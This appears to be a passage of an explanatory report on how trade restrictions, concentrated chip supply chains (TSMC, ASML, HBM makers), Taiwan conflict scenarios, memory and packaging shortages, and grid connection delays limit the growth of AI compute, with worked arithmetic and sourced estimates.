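# Trade restrictions, chip supply chains and scarce materials as limits on the growth of AI

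## What does AI need in order to scale?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced since about 2010 largely because developers have used more computing power, or compute. Compute comes from specialised chips, which are made through a supply chain that crosses several countries and need a great deal of electricity to run. A tariff, an export ban, a factory that takes years to build or a shortage of a refined metal can each restrict the supply of compute, and so limit how fast AI grows and where companies can build it.

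The models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. During training, the computer feeds the network text, makes it predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Scaling means doing this with more weights and more text, which requires more compute.

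As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a network of 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 17 days. Doubling both the weights and the text quadruples the number of operations, so the developer would need about 70 days with the same chips, or 40,000 chips to finish in 17 days.

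Developers accept such bills because the return has been predictable. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as model size, data and compute grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, the average error on text outside the training set, and C is compute. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and researchers fit the constants A and α to experiments. For language models α is often small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss would take a millionfold increase. Each further 11% cut requires another tenfold increase, which is why people in the field talk about compute in multiples.

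Researchers have observed this regularity only over the range they have tested. In practice, models with lower loss have also been more useful, though the two are not the same thing. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training with more compute, power and data has consistently improved performance. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this growth by running more chips side by side, training for longer and buying better chips.

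Some training methods can produce capable models with little additional compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o further training in step-by-step reasoning. The extra training likely used less than a tenth of the original compute, yet the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, can use even less. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But both methods depend on a large model that has already been trained, and the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI wrote. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that reasoning training draws on, also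 follows power laws. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size for a given compute budget rises predictably as the budget grows.

### Training and inference

Part of o1's gain came from letting the model work for longer on each question, which adds to the compute needed for inference (running a finished model for its users) rather than for training. A developer trains a given model once, but inference uses compute every time somebody asks something. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* (2026), the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim calculates that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to 100 times the compute. By contrast, a heavy user of most internet services, such as an office suite, costs the provider little more than a light one.

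Inference also depends on how fast chips can fetch data from memory, so a shortage of fast memory can hold back AI even where processors are plentiful. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) splits inference into two stages. In the first, the chips read the whole prompt at once, and the speed of arithmetic is the limit. In the second, they write the answer one token at a time and must fetch the weights from memory for every token. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At half a byte each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one fetch takes about 0.9 milliseconds whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred. Providers therefore batch many users together so that one fetch serves them all. In theory, with prompts of 8,000 tokens,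 moving data remains the slower part of the whole job until about 870 users share the rack.

Heim thinks the more useful distinction is between compute for research and development, which includes testing ideas as well as training, and compute for serving customers. He cites reports that roughly 60% goes to research and development. A company short of chips can give more compute to one only by taking it from the other.

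### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to measure total capacity. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, which the US firm Nvidia released in 2022 and which became the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents, or H100e, by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. The term "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and chips work faster at lower precision. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

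Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. Chips take time to install, so fewer were running than had been sold. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025; if it takes six, about 12 million were.

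H100e is based on a chip's peak arithmetic speed, as specified by its maker, and doesn't account for how fast the chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips. It is therefore a fair measure of how much hardware exists, but a rougher one of how much work that hardware can do. Epoch AI's hardware page, *AI chips*, reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

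The total computing power of new chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which training compute for the leading models has grown. Both rates can hold for a while because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had perhaps 20% to 30% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples, hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production.

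### From a design to a powered data centre

The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* divides chipmaking into four steps: design, wafer production, fabrication, and a final step of assembly, testing and packaging. An AI chip also needs special memory beside it, as well as a server, a building and a power supply.

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Google first design the chip, deciding what it must do and how to arrange its billions of transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the arithmetic. They use software to lay out the circuits, simulate them and prepare the layout for the factory. Nobody could design a chip of this size without this software. Most of these companies don't own a chip factory, so they send the finished design to a company that does.

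Separately, a wafer maker produces a bar of very pure silicon, slices it into thin discs called wafers, and polishes them "to extreme smoothness", in the words of ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. The wafers then go to a fabrication plant, or fab. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns the fabs that make nearly all leading AI chips.

In the fab, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a material that changes under light. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and its optics shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. The machine shifts the wafer a little and prints the next copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that use it. Next, chemicals etch away whatever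 the photoresist no longer covers, and doping adds impurities that give small regions of the silicon the electrical properties a transistor needs, as imec's *How are microchips made?* explains. The fab repeats this process to build up the chip layer by layer. A semiconductor can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in Marciniak (2026), *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*.

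The wafer yields bare processors, or dies. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit close to the processor and feed it data. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks into one working unit with very short, dense connections between them. TSMC's main packaging method is called CoWoS. A fault at this stage can ruin several expensive dies at once.

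Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and fit the boards into servers and racks with cooling and network links. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so a late delivery of switches or optical cables can leave finished chips idle.

The racks go into a data centre, which supplies power and removes heat. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the whole site draws roughly twice what its chips do. A site that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore run about half a million chips. Building a site of that size takes about two years.

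### The binding constraint

The input in shortest supply relative to need, called the binding constraint, alone determines how much new AI compute can be built. Suppose that next year's supply of processors would allow 10 units of new compute, the supply of memory 8 and the supply of electricity 12. The world gets 8 units, and doubling the electricity would not change that. If memory makers expand production enough for 11 units, the total rises only to 10, because processors are then the short input. A Stanford course page on AI compute writes this rule as a minimum over chips, memory, energy and networking, and traces it to Liebig's law of the minimum.

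On this logic, the effects of separate shortages do not add together. A new limit on electricity does not reduce output while memory is the tightest limit, unless it pushes electricity below 8. Anyone who argues that an input is holding AI back therefore has to show not only that it is scarce, but that it is scarcer, relative to need, than everything else in the chain.

The rule assumes that AI needs its inputs in fixed proportions, but engineers can change those proportions to some extent. Kimi K2.6's designers, for example, compress the record of the conversation that the chips must keep rereading. This roughly quadruples one part of the arithmetic but greatly reduces memory traffic, which is the scarcer input. More efficient chips similarly reduce the electricity needed for a given amount of computation, with computation per watt rising about 40% a year. The scarcest input can also differ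 by region, since one region may have spare power and no chips while another has the reverse.

A shortage of a cheap input can limit chip production as much as a shortage of an expensive one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the supply chain, bases this argument on cost shares. A small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to that input's share of the total. If a metal makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip and its price goes up tenfold, the chip costs only 0.9% more. But if the metal is unavailable and nothing can replace it, the chip can't be made at all. Marciniak makes the same point about cheap chemicals that must be extremely pure, because a fab needs a long time to approve a new supplier.

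### Three kinds of limit

Some limits come from government policy. A government can ban a sale, require a licence for it or tax it. Buyers can still get taxed goods at a higher price, but not banned ones. The government can keep either measure for as long as it wants or change it with little notice. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and later that year it partly loosened them.

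Other limits come from a lack of factories rather than legal restrictions, and these supply chains cannot grow quickly. According to Heim, TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a fab and could not keep it about 80% busy, so it does not build one just because a customer is enthusiastic. Makers of gas turbines are just as wary after a decade of flat sales, and memory companies lack the clean rooms they would need to expand. Such limits last for years. Akimitsu cites figures of about two years for a large data centre and four to eight for a new transmission line. Only companies with the money and know-how can lift these limits, though governments can help with subsidies and faster permits.

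The third possibility is physical scarcity, meaning that the earth holds too little of a material, or too little that anyone can extract at a bearable cost. It could last indefinitely, because no government can repeal it and the ways around it are new deposits, recycling and substitutes. Other kinds of shortage are easily mistaken for it. For every mineral with reported reserves that Akimitsu examined, supply is least concentrated in the ground and most concentrated at the refining stage. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has no reported reserves because it occurs in traces throughout the world's aluminium ores, but China refines nearly all of it. A gallium shortage would result from government action or a lack of refineries, both of which can change.

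One kind of limit can also turn into another. The United States and its allies restrict sales of EUV machines to China. If they lifted the restrictions tomorrow, Chinese companies would still need years to install the machines and learn to run them, so a supply-chain limit would remain. Marciniak argues that restrictions do their worst damage early, while buyers have no approved alternative, and that over a longer period they push buyers to stockpile, find substitutes and build parallel industries.

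## Where does the chip supply chain depend on one firm or country?

A buyer who loses a supplier can go to another, provided another exists. At some steps of chipmaking none does. Akimitsu compared the steps on one scale, with data as of July 2026, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which US competition authorities use to judge mergers. To calculate it, take each firm's share of the market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

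HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Three companies hold the whole market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with shares of about 57%, 22% and 21%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage shares. It ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The HHI for HBM is about 4,174 (57² + 22² + 21²), the same as for a market with 2.4 equal-sized firms (10,000 / 4,174). US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

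| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Several cloud companies compete to rent out computing power, but earlier steps in the supply chain have fewer suppliers. ASML is the only company that sells the machines needed to print the finest circuits. Akimitsu calls such steps chokepoints and argues that competition law can do little about them. A regulator can block a merger between two cloud companies, but it cannot create a competitor to ASML.

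The scores are approximate, although they are given to four digits. For cloud services, Akimitsu uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing power. The packaging score covers CoWoS, TSMC's own method, so TSMC's 90% share is partly a result of how Akimitsu defined the market. A wider definition would include rivals such as ASE, which is growing in advanced packaging according to Zeng (2026), writing for the market research firm IDC. That would reduce the measured dependence on TSMC more than the dependence on the region, because ASE is also Taiwanese, and companies from Taiwan and China hold over 70% of the market for outsourced packaging and testing.

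For some steps Akimitsu gives only the leader's share, and two of those figures look old. The study puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip fabrication at 92% and one firm's share of AI chips at 86%. A note dates both figures to 2025, but the text cites a 2021 report for them. The 86% is also hard to reconcile with newer data from Epoch AI, which estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had supplied about half of all AI chips sold and just over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Even a 66% share would alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 4,400, slightly above the index for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

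An index of firms also leaves out their location. Two of the three HBM makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and scoring the market by home country instead of by company raises its score from 4,174 to about 6,600. Because the table scores each step separately, it also doesn't show that TSMC does both the fabrication and most of the packaging, largely in Taiwan.

### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

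Recent figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from 62% to 92%, largely because sources define "advanced" differently. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations that pack transistors more densely. Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* gives 92% for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 10 nm and smaller. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) gives 66% with a cutoff of 16 nm, which is a generation or two older. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, which uses similar TrendForce figures, reports 68% at 16 nm and smaller but 80% for processes that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

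The low end of the range, 62%, comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026), which used 2024 data on production capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Capacity data cover factories regardless of what they make, so the total probably includes Intel's and Samsung's plants for PC and phone processors. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market (making chips to other companies' designs) at over 78%. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in reporting a high figure, though Bloomberg Economics puts TSMC's share alone at 70% of the same market by revenue.

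For AI chips, the higher figures are closer to the truth. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, factories in Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its plants, make about 90% of the logic chips needed for AI. Huawei is the main chip designer that doesn't rely on TSMC. It uses a separate manufacturing chain and, by Epoch AI's count, made roughly 6% of the AI chips produced in 2025.

Competition among chip designers does little to reduce dependence on TSMC, because they rely on the same manufacturer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the newest AI chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Meta have all moved to TSMC's 3 nm process, along with Nvidia's central processors and the switches that connect the chips. An AI developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's still depends on TSMC. New factories in other countries should somewhat reduce dependence on Taiwan. SemiMedia's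 *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reports a TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall to about 55% by 2030.

### Expensive inputs and missing inputs

Concentration alone does not determine how much damage a supplier can do. The input's share of the product's cost matters too, and it is the basis of Akimitsu's argument that a cheap input threatens chipmakers through its absence and hardly at all through its price. If C is the cost of making one chip, p is the price of the input and θ is the input's share of the cost, then

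∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

In words, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the cost of the chip by θ%.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) reports that TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total, but spent only about $3 billion on it, or under 3% of revenue.

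Electricity makes up around 6% of TSMC's costs, or about 3% of its revenue, since the company keeps roughly half its revenue as operating profit. By Akimitsu's rule, a 70% rise in the power price would add about 4% to the cost of a chip. Nvidia, which sells the finished product at a gross margin of 70% to 75%, could easily absorb that increase. Epoch AI concluded in April that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs.

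The same war cut off about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and which has no obvious replacement for that purpose. The danger for fabs was running short of helium rather than paying more for it. Epoch AI still thought AI chip production would probably continue, because by one estimate chipmakers use only 24% of the world's helium. They can outbid hospitals, laboratories and other buyers, who then go short instead.

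This qualifies Akimitsu's rule. A partial loss of a cheap input does little harm to chipmakers if many other industries use it too, because chipmakers can outbid them. The loss is much more serious when the input is specific to chipmaking. Nobody outside the chip industry has EUV machines to sell, for example. Barrot and Sauvagnat, whose 2016 study Akimitsu cites, found a similar pattern in other industries. When natural disasters hit suppliers, their customers suffered most where the input was specific and hard to replace.

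How soon the loss of a supplier causes harm depends on whether it supplies a machine or a material. If ASML stopped work tomorrow, no one could add EUV capacity, but TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already owns for as long as spare parts and servicing lasted. If TSMC stopped, the supply of new AI chips would end almost at once, even though ASML's market has the higher HHI.

### Why rivals have not caught up

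With margins like these, one would expect competitors to appear. Several obstacles stand in their way, and money removes only some of them.

ASML is hard to replace partly because of its suppliers. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the high-power laser for its EUV machines, after decades of joint development with ASML. A competitor would need to match the work of these specialists as well as ASML's own, or persuade them to supply it. TSMC depends on a similar network of toolmakers and chemical companies, many of which have engineers close to its fabs.

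Chipmakers also need skill in running the process. Whether a fab makes money depends on its yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Suppose, as a simplification, that a die has to survive 1,000 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the dies will work. If each succeeds 99.99% of the time, 90% will. Engineers make these small improvements by producing large numbers of wafers, tracing the faults and adjusting the machines. Economists call this learning by doing. A newcomer with the same equipment but little experience throws away more of its output, so it has to charge more or lose money, and it wins fewer of the orders it needs to improve. Akimitsu uses learning by doing to explain why few companies challenge China in metal refining, and the same reasoning applies to chips.

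The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mentions reports that a good part of TSMC's advantage lies in its engineers and in knowledge that only a few people have. TSMC is building plants abroad but keeps its leading-edge research in Taiwan, along with the pilot runs in which engineers first get a new process to work, according to Haver Analytics. Fortune (2026) also reports that many of its core research activities are there. A TSMC plant abroad can therefore make good chips and still depend on Taiwan to develop the next generation.

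Customers are also slow to switch manufacturers. A designer lays out a chip for one manufacturer's process, following its rules on spacing, voltage and materials. To switch to Samsung or Intel, the designer must redo much of the layout, order test chips and check that they run reliably before placing a large order. The designer must also hand over its most valuable designs. Haver Analytics attributes TSMC's lead partly to its record of protecting customers' intellectual property, along with its early specialisation and fast expansion. TSMC also sells no chips of its own, so customers aren't giving their designs to a competitor.

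### Losing Taiwan's factories

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Bloomberg Economics modelled the cost of a conflict, and its assumptions matter as much as the totals.

In the blockade scenario, Chinese ships and aircraft cut Taiwan off for a year. The fabs survive, but they can't ship chips out or bring materials in. Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries that use chips cut their output in line with the missing supply, so production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and that of cars and home electronics by 30%. World GDP is 5.3%, or about $5.9 trillion, lower in the first year. GDP falls by 3.2% in the US, 8.9% in China and 12.5% in Taiwan.

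In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, the United States intervenes, trade between the US and China stops, and fighting disrupts ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. Advanced electronics production outside China falls by 75%. The war costs the world $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of GDP, with losses of 6.6% in the US, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea. Bloomberg Economics assumes a 40% loss for Taiwan based on other modern wars, rather than calculating it with its model. For simplicity, it also assumes the war lasts a year, though it considers a few months plausible.

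These totals depend heavily on how easily industry could manage without the missing chips. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, which presents an earlier version of the model, lists this as a key uncertainty. That version assumed a war would cut advanced electronics by 85%, compared with 75% in the 2026 version. Stockpiles and redesigned products would lower the cost. Bloomberg Economics estimates a loss of more than 15% of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stopped altogether. The Rhodium Group estimates that a year-long blockade would cost about $1.6 trillion, but this covers only the losses of industries that use the chips, and Stimson Center calls it conservative.

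Neither estimate measures the loss of computing power for AI. Unlike a phone maker, which needs new chips to have anything to sell, an AI company that stops receiving chips can keep running the ones it has. It may also have chips still to install, because installation lags behind sales. If supply had stopped at the end of 2025, when 4 to 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running, working compute could still have risen by between a quarter and two thirds.

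AI would grow more slowly. By Epoch AI's count, quarterly additions double about every nine months. If the installed total grows at the same rate, it becomes 2.5 times as large in one year and 6.3 times as large in two. The table shows how far the world would fall behind that trend, assuming that no installed chip fails and that the surviving factories keep expanding at the old rate.

| Share of new AI chips lost | World stock after one year, as a share of trend | After two years |
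|---|---|---|
| 62% | 63% | 48% |
| 90% | 46% | 24% |
| 100% | 40% | 16% |

The 62% row uses the Bloomberg Economics figure for all advanced logic chips, and probably understates the loss for AI. The 90% row is closer to Taiwan's actual share of AI chips. Even that row may understate the initial loss, because TSMC also does nearly all the advanced packaging in Taiwan. A processor made in another country is of little use until someone can package it with its memory. A war would also threaten the supply of memory, since South Korea makes much of it and would lose access to its shipping lanes.

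If no new chips were available, old ones might stay useful for longer than they do now. Epoch AI found that a leading AI chip typically trains its last frontier model 3.9 years after its release. Companies stop using chips for this purpose mainly because newer ones do more computation per dollar and per watt, and seldom because the old ones break. Without newer chips, how long old ones stayed in use would depend on failures and the supply of spare parts. The existing chips would also be unevenly spread between countries. The forum post suggests that the US might keep much of its lead over China in a war, since it would start with more chips and would stop selling them to China, but its author says this is uncertain.

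Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, and exports to take months to restart if the fabs have stood idle. Published guesses differ enormously on how long recovery would take if fighting destroyed the fabs. The forum post cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would drop to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 15-year estimate looks too bleak because, by Bloomberg Economics' count, 38% of the most advanced logic capacity and 69% of the less advanced capacity lie outside Taiwan, and those factories are far beyond what existed in the early 2000s. The 20-month estimate seems optimistic if know-how and packaging are lost along with the buildings. Even a 20-month gap would be a serious setback, because on the recent trend the world's stock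 of AI compute would otherwise have grown 4.7-fold in that time.

Bloomberg Economics gives a low probability to both a war and a full blockade for now, and thinks rising tension short of either is more likely. Bettors on the prediction market Manifold were more worried when the forum post appeared, putting the chance of an invasion at around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, although the post's author thought the first number a bit high. Some writers think the dependence makes war less likely. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that a Dutch lithography machine may deter a war over Taiwan where aircraft carriers would not. The 8.9% and 11% losses in the model imply that China's own industries would suffer, but it is unclear whether that would stop a government that regards unification as a central goal.

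Taiwan lies on an active fault zone, so an earthquake could disrupt chip supply without any political decision. TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake* warns that damage to the island's fabs could affect Nvidia and data centre projects worth billions. Disruption so far has been milder. After the April 2024 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC said that more than 70% of its tools were running again within ten hours.

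A worse earthquake, closer to the main fabs, might stop them for months. If production of AI chips stopped for three months and then returned to its earlier path, the world's stock of these chips would be about 21% below trend at the worst point and 10% below at the end of the year. The percentage shortfall would shrink because each later quarter would add more chips than the lost quarter would have. In a blockade or a war, the shortfall would keep growing for as long as the factories stayed shut.

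## Are chips or electricity the tighter limit today?

Even with every chip factory in Taiwan running, AI companies can't get as much computing power as they are willing to pay for. Some analysts blame a shortage of chips, and others blame a shortage of electricity to run them. In the United States, evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are the tighter limit, though not by much, and power could overtake them within two years. In China, chips are the tighter limit by a wide margin.

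### World supply in 2026

Quarterly sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. If the cumulative total sold also grows 2.5-fold this year, it will rise from 20 million H100e in late 2025 to about 50 million at the end of 2026. About 30 million of those would be sold this year, more than in all previous years combined. This is an extrapolation, and most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

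Recent sales look broadly consistent with it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its quarter in July, so growth may have dipped between generations and could pick up again.

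### The parts that run short

An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, and the shortage has moved from one to another. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they were already buying nearly all the HBM and CoWoS packaging, so to get more of those they had to wait for new capacity.

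Packaging was the tightest part of the chip supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. By March 2026 SemiAnalysis thought the shortage was easing, partly because TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make. Chip designers can also send some packaging work to ASE, Amkor or Intel. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* also describes packaging as looser in the first half of 2026.

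High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarce part during 2025. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about $20 billion of the increase went on HBM. Each new generation of chips carries more of it. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin chips, for example, carry 50% more than Blackwell.

Memory makers can convert ordinary production lines to HBM, but a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving this year. Memory makers also have less reason to convert than they used to, because ordinary memory has become so expensive that by March 2026 it earned about the same margin as HBM sold under existing contracts.

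Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* (April 2026) forecasts a longer shortage, of at least three years.

Processors are now scarce as well. The main AI chips are all moving to TSMC's 3 nm process, and SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. In 2025, AI chip designers could get more capacity by outbidding phone makers, but by 2027 they will have taken nearly all they can get that way. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some steps to other fabs. But TSMC can't install many more machines until it has built more clean rooms, and a new fab takes two to three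 years. TSMC planned to spend about $55 billion on expansion in 2026, 34% more than in 2025, but SemiAnalysis still expected it to fall short of demand for two years.

The shortages of wafers and memory interact. SemiAnalysis estimates that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. But each chip would need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and memory makers have already sold most of this year's supply.

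Later in the decade, the limit may become the supply of EUV machines from ASML. *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) summarises an interview in which Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued that EUV machines, rather than power or buildings, will hold AI back in the long run. This is compatible with TSMC's current shortage of clean rooms, because the supply of machines will matter more once the rooms are ready.

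Some cheaper parts are also in short supply. A packaged chip sits on a substrate, a small, very dense circuit board with layers of woven glass cloth that keep it from warping. In *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), Borecraft expects the shortage of T-glass, the grade of cloth these substrates need, to last until at least 2027. Borecraft drafted the article with AI assistance and relied on other outlets' reporting, so the article is weaker evidence than the figures for memory and wafers.

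The Economist traces the shortages to cautious suppliers. Between 2024 and 2026 the five largest US cloud companies raised their combined capital spending by 190%, to $677 billion. The 50 or so largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment raised theirs by only 45%, to $223 billion. TSMC's capital spending has fallen as a share of its sales, from around half in 2022 to a third.

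### Evidence from prices

The rent for an H100 rose by around 30% between November 2025 and April 2026, The Economist reports, though it would normally fall as better chips arrive. SemiAnalysis asked the smaller cloud companies it knew for spare clusters and found that other customers had already booked everything.

So computing power is scarce, but the rental price of an H100 doesn't show why. A rented H100 is already in a building with electricity, so its price would rise whether the world was short of chips or of powered buildings for them.

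Memory prices are more useful here, because phones and laptops don't compete with data centres for grid connections. Chip designers are still bidding for memory. If electricity were the only limit on AI, they would soon have more memory than they could use and would stop. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reported in February that memory prices were doubling again, in a once-in-four-decades shortage.

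Demand for AI chips drove up the prices of phones, cars and games consoles in 2025, according to Epoch AI, because the same companies make memory for AI chips and for these products. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that more expensive memory was raising both the cost of making phones and the prices buyers pay. Apple and other phone companies had ordered parts expecting sales to grow slightly in 2026, but SemiAnalysis expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by 10% to 15%.

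Such a slump would add only modestly to the supply of memory for AI. SemiAnalysis calculated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM, counted in bits. By the same arithmetic, a 15% fall would release the equivalent of nearly half that demand. But HBM needs three times the wafer capacity per bit, so the factory space freed by a 15% fall could make only enough HBM to meet about 16% of the year's demand. The gain is probably smaller still, because SemiAnalysis thinks memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10% to 15%.

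High memory prices are some evidence that chips are the tighter limit, but they aren't conclusive. Companies order parts long before they install the finished chips, so they may be buying for data centers that will open behind schedule. Still, a company with a large stock of chips it couldn't power would be unlikely to offer to finance a memory factory.

### Getting power to a site

The United States has fuel and knows how to build power plants, but it lacks a quick way to connect them, or their customers, to the grid. Before a new plant or a large data centre can join, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and whether the lines and substations need upgrades. Works in Progress, a magazine, describes a severe backlog of these studies. The median wait for a power plant to be connected has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. CSIS's *The Electricity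 Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years for data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest data centre market in the world.

The queue of large projects waiting for power in the US exaggerates real demand. SemiAnalysis counts over a terawatt of them, more than 13 times the 75 GW that Kandek gives for existing data centres. Most are highly speculative, and many have no financing or equipment orders.

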